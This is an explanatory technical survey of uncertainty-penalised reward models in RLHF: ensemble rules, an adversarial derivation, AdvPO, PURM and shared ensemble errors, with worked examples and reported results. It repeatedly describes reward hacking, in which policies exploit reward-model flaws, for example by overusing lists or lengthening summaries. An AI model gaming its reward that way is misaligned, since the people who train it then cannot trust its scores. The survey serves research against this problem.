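Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same preference pairs. The models differed only in the random starting weights of their output layers and in the order of the training data. The researchers tested three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k into one reward:

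- the mean, μ
- the minimum, min r_i
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − λσ²

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores, while σ(…) with brackets is still the logistic function.

Suppose five models score an ordinary reply to the professor's email 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and a very strange reply 6, 4, 3, 2 and 0. The variances are 0.5 and 5, dividing the squared deviations by one less than the number of models. With λ = 0.5, the rules give these rewards:

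| Rule | Ordinary reply | Strange reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.75 | 0.5 |

The strange reply has the higher mean, but the other two rules rank the ordinary reply first. Under the variance rule, the ordinary reply ranks first once λ exceeds 0.22.

### One formula behind the three rules

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived all three rules from one problem. They start with a probability distribution p over the possible rewards for an answer, such as the spread of an ensemble's scores. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q but must pay β · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

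min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The proof resembles the one for the KL-penalised policy. Let Q* be p multiplied by exp(−r/β) and rescaled to sum to one. The expression in curly brackets then equals −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)] + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*), and the last term is zero only when Q equals Q*.

A very large β makes any change too expensive, so the effective reward approaches the mean. As β goes to zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the worst score, which gives the minimum. If p is Gaussian, E_p[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the effective reward is exactly

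μ − σ²/2β.

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

When β = 10, applying the full formula to the five scores in the example gives the strange reply 2.80 and the ordinary one 1.98. When β = 1, the order reverses, with 1.42 for the strange reply and 1.80 for the ordinary one. If the reference policy gives each reply half the time and the policy's own KL coefficient is also 1, the optimal policy gives the strange reply 73 per cent of the time when the reward is the mean score, and 41 per cent of the time when the reward comes from the formula.

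The Gaussian version can penalize a reply far too heavily. At β = 0.2 it gives the strange reply −9.5, although no model scored that reply below 0, while the full formula gives 0.32. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71 per cent with five models.

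They also use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which isn't logically required but leaves one less setting to tune. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their main PPO runs, which would imply λ = 50, but λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may partly compensate for poorly estimated uncertainty, but they report no experiments.

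Subtracting uncertainty is also a choice. A Bayesian version of the derivation gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward for uncertain answers. The argument for subtracting is that training favours answers with high scores, so it tends to find those whose rewards are overestimated.

### Why the difference is the right thing to measure

Preference pairs determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the models in an ensemble can differ in their overall score level. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum and median of the ensemble's scores meaningless. It also distorts the variance.

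Suppose three reward models score an answer 5, 1 and 9, and score a reference answer to the same prompt 3, −1 and 7. Every model scores the first answer exactly 2 above the reference, so the variance of the difference is zero, even though the first answer's scores alone have a variance of 16, which suggests high uncertainty.

That spread would be harmless if it were the same for every answer to the prompt, because a shared penalty cancels just as a baseline does. It causes problems when the models really disagree about an answer. We can call the first answer A and suppose the models give another answer, B, scores of 5, 3 and 7.

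| Answer | Scores | Variance of scores | Differences from reference | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 9 | 16 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| B | 5, 3, 7 | 4 | 2, 4, 0 | 4 |

With λ = 0.5, the variance rule gives A −3 and B 3 on the raw scores, but A 2 and B 0 on the differences. B, the disputed answer, comes out ahead on the raw scores because the models' disagreement about it happens to offset the difference in their levels. Taking the minimum also wrongly favours B on the raw scores, with 1 for A and 3 for B, but gives 2 and 0 on the differences.

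A baseline can therefore affect an uncertainty penalty, even though it cancels from an ordinary reward, provided that each model's own baseline score is subtracted before measuring the spread across models. The reference answer should be one that the models score fairly consistently compared with other answers, because variation in its score across models adds to the uncertainty of the differences.

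Eisenstein and colleagues use another remedy, adding a small multiple of (r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))² to each model's training loss to pull the sum of the two scores in a pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, applies the same correction and describes it as crucial but often overlooked. The term constrains the level of the scores only on the training pairs, so the models' levels may still differ on new prompts.

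The level also matters when interpreting examples of disagreement. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models in the same way and found that their scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of this variation may be differences in level that have no effect on the policy.

Their own method keeps the average score as the reward but multiplies each answer's KL penalty by the variance of its score. They give the resulting policy as π_ref · exp(r/(βσ²)), rescaled to sum to one. This cannot be right in general, because adding the same constant to every score changes the formula's result but not which policy is best. For example, if two answers have scores of 2 and 1 and variances of 1 and 0.5, the formula scales their reference probabilities equally when β = 1. Adding 100 to both scores makes it overwhelmingly favour the second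 answer. The exact solution subtracts a constant that depends on the prompt from each score before dividing by the variance.

### The linear case

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show how the data determine this uncertainty when the reward is linear. An answer's reward is θ · φ(x,y), where φ is a known list of features and θ is a list of unknown weights. Each comparison contributes only the difference d between the two answers' features, and the matrix S is the average of d dᵀ over all pairs. The comparisons contain a lot of information about θ in directions where S is large.

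Their pessimistic method considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the labels and judges a policy by the worst of them. If φ̄ is the average of the features of the policy's answers and θ̂ the best-fitting set of weights, this worst case is

(φ̄ − v) · θ̂ − f √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ (S + εI)⁻¹ (φ̄ − v)).

The number f sets the width of the confidence region, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small number that makes the matrix invertible. The vector v, which contains the features of a reference, shifts the first term by the same amount for every policy but can greatly change the penalty.

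Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has d = (0, 1) or its negative, so the labels give no information about the first weight. With ε = 0.01, the square root for the first answer is 10.05 if v is zero and 0.995 if v is (1, 0). As ε shrinks, the first value grows without limit and the second approaches 1. Without a reference, almost all of the penalty comes from the first feature, which cannot affect the choice between the answers because both share it.

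They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. They also construct a problem with four options in which picking the highest estimated reward has an average shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above one. The pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The algorithm does not carry over directly to rewards computed by a whole neural network, because the set of plausible weights is much harder to search.

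### An adversary with reference answers

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, make the problem manageable by treating only the reward model's output layer as uncertain. An answer's score is w · e(x,y), where e(x,y) is its hidden representation and w the weights of that layer. For a single answer, the uncertainty is

b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

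where b sets the width of the confidence region and M adds up e eᵀ over all the answers in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty is low for answers whose representations resemble those in the data. This requires only one reward model, and M⁻¹ can be computed once before reinforcement learning. The theoretical justification assumes an infinitely wide network.

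Their training method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible weights:

max over π, min over w of { E_π[w · e(x,y)] − E[w · e(x,y_ref)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

The reference answers y_ref can be good answers chosen by people or answers from the starting model. The worst-case improvement is the estimated improvement minus b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g), where g is the policy's average representation minus the average representation of the reference answers. The subtracted term has the same form as the linear penalty, with v equal to the reference answers' average representation.

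The adversary must choose one set of weights for all answers, which makes the method less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. Suppose a feature is +1 in half of a policy's answers and −1 in the other half, its reference average is 0, and its weight might be wrong by 1 in either direction. Separate penalties lower every answer's reward by 1. But errors in the weight cancel out across the two halves, so the policy's average reward is not uncertain.

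M is computed from individual answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues' matrix is computed from differences between answers. This is a weakness of M because a feature that both answers in every pair share looks well measured, although the labels contain no information about its weight. The reference answers reduce this problem by removing features they share with the policy's answers.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on HH-RLHF conversations and Reddit summaries. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won, tied and lost.

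| Opponent | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty estimate, separate penalties | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Variance rule, three 3B reward models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Variance rule, three 7B reward models | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
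| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost against every opponent, but much of its success on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. Its lead over PPO on summaries drops from 57 points to 16 when PPO uses them too. This is surprising, because with a fixed reward model, subtracting a reference score leaves PPO's optimum unchanged. The subtraction may have made PPO's training more stable, which would indirectly support contrastive rewards in practice. On conversations, the lead hardly changed. The table doesn't directly compare the two versions of PPO.

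### How long the penalties delay the decline

Coste and colleagues tested their ensembles with Gao and colleagues' design. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels in one version of the data. Each model in the main ensembles had only 44 million parameters.

The best-of-n experiments used values of n up to 12,500. All three rules (mean, minimum and variance) raised the final gold score above the average for single models, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no over-optimisation with either kind of label. The mean did over-optimise with noisy labels, which makes sense because one model with a large error can still pull the average up.

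PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited improvement. An uncertainty penalty can therefore let a policy move further from its starting point, but these results depend on an artificial judge and random label errors.

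The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM; Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gets its uncertainty from a single network that returns a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. It predicts the preference between two answers by averaging the logistic function over a Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂², so ordinary preference pairs are enough to train both outputs.

PURM does not subtract the standard deviation. Its penalty is based on how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with another's:

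√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

During reinforcement learning, the method averages this overlap across earlier answers and subtracts ten times the result from the mean reward. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on HH-RLHF prompts, using reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with those from GPT-4o.

| Reward | Training step with the best win rate | Best win rate |
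|---|---|---|
| One standard model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline by 40 per cent, and PURM delayed it by 50 per cent. Simple averaging delayed it as long as the two pessimistic rules did, so the ensembles' delay may not come from penalising uncertainty. Only PURM clearly raised the best win rate. All the reported steps are multiples of 64, which suggests PURM's peak came just one measurement after the ensembles' peaks. The researchers used the test prompts to pick each peak and did not report variation between training runs.

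PURM's penalty mattered in these experiments. With a weight of zero, training went about as badly as with a standard reward model, and with a weight of 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. But overlap is a doubtful measure of uncertainty. If two answers both have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1 when their means are equal and 0.14 when their means are 4 apart. An answer that scores far above the others therefore gets a much smaller penalty than a typical answer, although extreme scores are a common sign of over-optimisation. The comparison also mixes answers to different prompts, and the labels do not determine how reward levels compare across prompts.

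Accounting for uncertainty can reduce risk without raising the average return. In simulations with widely varying uncertainty, Banerjee and Gopalan's variance-aware method and an ordinary one both had an average return of 4.64, but the standard deviation of the returns was 0.04 with the variance-aware method and 0.13 with the ordinary one. Banerjee and Gopalan also prove that their policy is less likely than the ordinary method's to be worse than the reference policy, assuming independent Gaussian errors and a quadratic penalty in place of KL.

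*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards when either the reward model or the human annotations are uncertain. It reports 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. That figure comes from small grid worlds, so it is weak evidence about language models.

### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ. If five reward models all overrate an answer by 3, their scores have zero variance, and the mean, the minimum and the entropic formula all give the same inflated score.

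Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors by building more varied ensembles than usual. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. Within each size, the reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and conversations.

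Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling with the largest summarization reward models, summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained models beat the starting model's summaries 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent when the models differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent with a single model. Pessimistic rules for combining the scores added little, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

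Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every model in the ensemble shared. Lists appeared in about 8 per cent of the answers in the helpfulness data but in roughly half of those from a policy trained with an ensemble. Training on summary quality made summaries twice as long, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers. The policies' outputs had moved far from the preference data, where the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction. The study used human preference data for conversations and summary quality, which may help explain why it found ensembles less effective than Coste and colleagues did.

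*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that training on the average of many reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero. Adding more models does not remove errors they share. The gap between the two results can grow exponentially with the size of the error divided by the KL coefficient β. A shared overestimate of 3 multiplies an answer's probability relative to a correctly scored one by about 20 when β = 1, and by more than three million when β = 0.2.

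The obvious remedy is to make the ensemble's members more varied, but pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) instead adds several small trainable components to one model and trains them to differ. This saves memory, but the components still share the same pretrained model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, AdvPO beat a version of this method by 65.5 to 19 per cent on conversations and by 84 to 16 on summaries.

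### Whether the uncertainty estimates are right

An uncertainty penalty also needs a well-calibrated reward model. For example, answers that the model gives an 80 per cent chance of winning a comparison should win about 80 per cent of the time. The penalty on doubtful answers is too small if the model is overconfident, and it can suppress good answers if the model is underconfident. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary labels make calibration harder because they do not record how strong a preference is.

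Sun and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates change when they should. As they reversed more of the training labels, PURM's estimates rose until half the labels were wrong and then fell. They should fall past that point, because most of the labels then agree on the reversed preference. The estimates were also higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for familiar chat. The ensembles in the same tests showed neither pattern clearly. However, a new language is easier to recognise than a flattering answer in a familiar language.

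*RewardUQ* compared two types of ensemble, a Bayesian output layer, and a method that randomly disables parts of a policy trained with DPO, and found that none was consistently best. The starting model strongly affected the results, and methods that left it unchanged did better when it had already been trained to score answers. As model size increased, the combined measure of accuracy and confidence improved less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not test whether better results on this measure lead to better policies.

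The way *RewardUQ* calculates confidence bounds also shows why differences between scores matter. It takes the highest plausible score for one answer and the lowest for the other, as if the two could vary independently. For the three models that score an answer 5, 1 and 9 and the reference 3, −1 and 7, the difference is always 2, but intervals of one standard deviation around each mean would allow anything from −6 to 10. Centring the scores during training reduces this problem but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

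*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the uncertainty with conformal prediction and uses it to reweight GRPO's advantages, so that unreliable rewards have less influence. It reports better calibration and less reward hacking than standard GRPO on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. But the usual conformal guarantee may not hold once reinforcement learning has changed which answers the policy writes.
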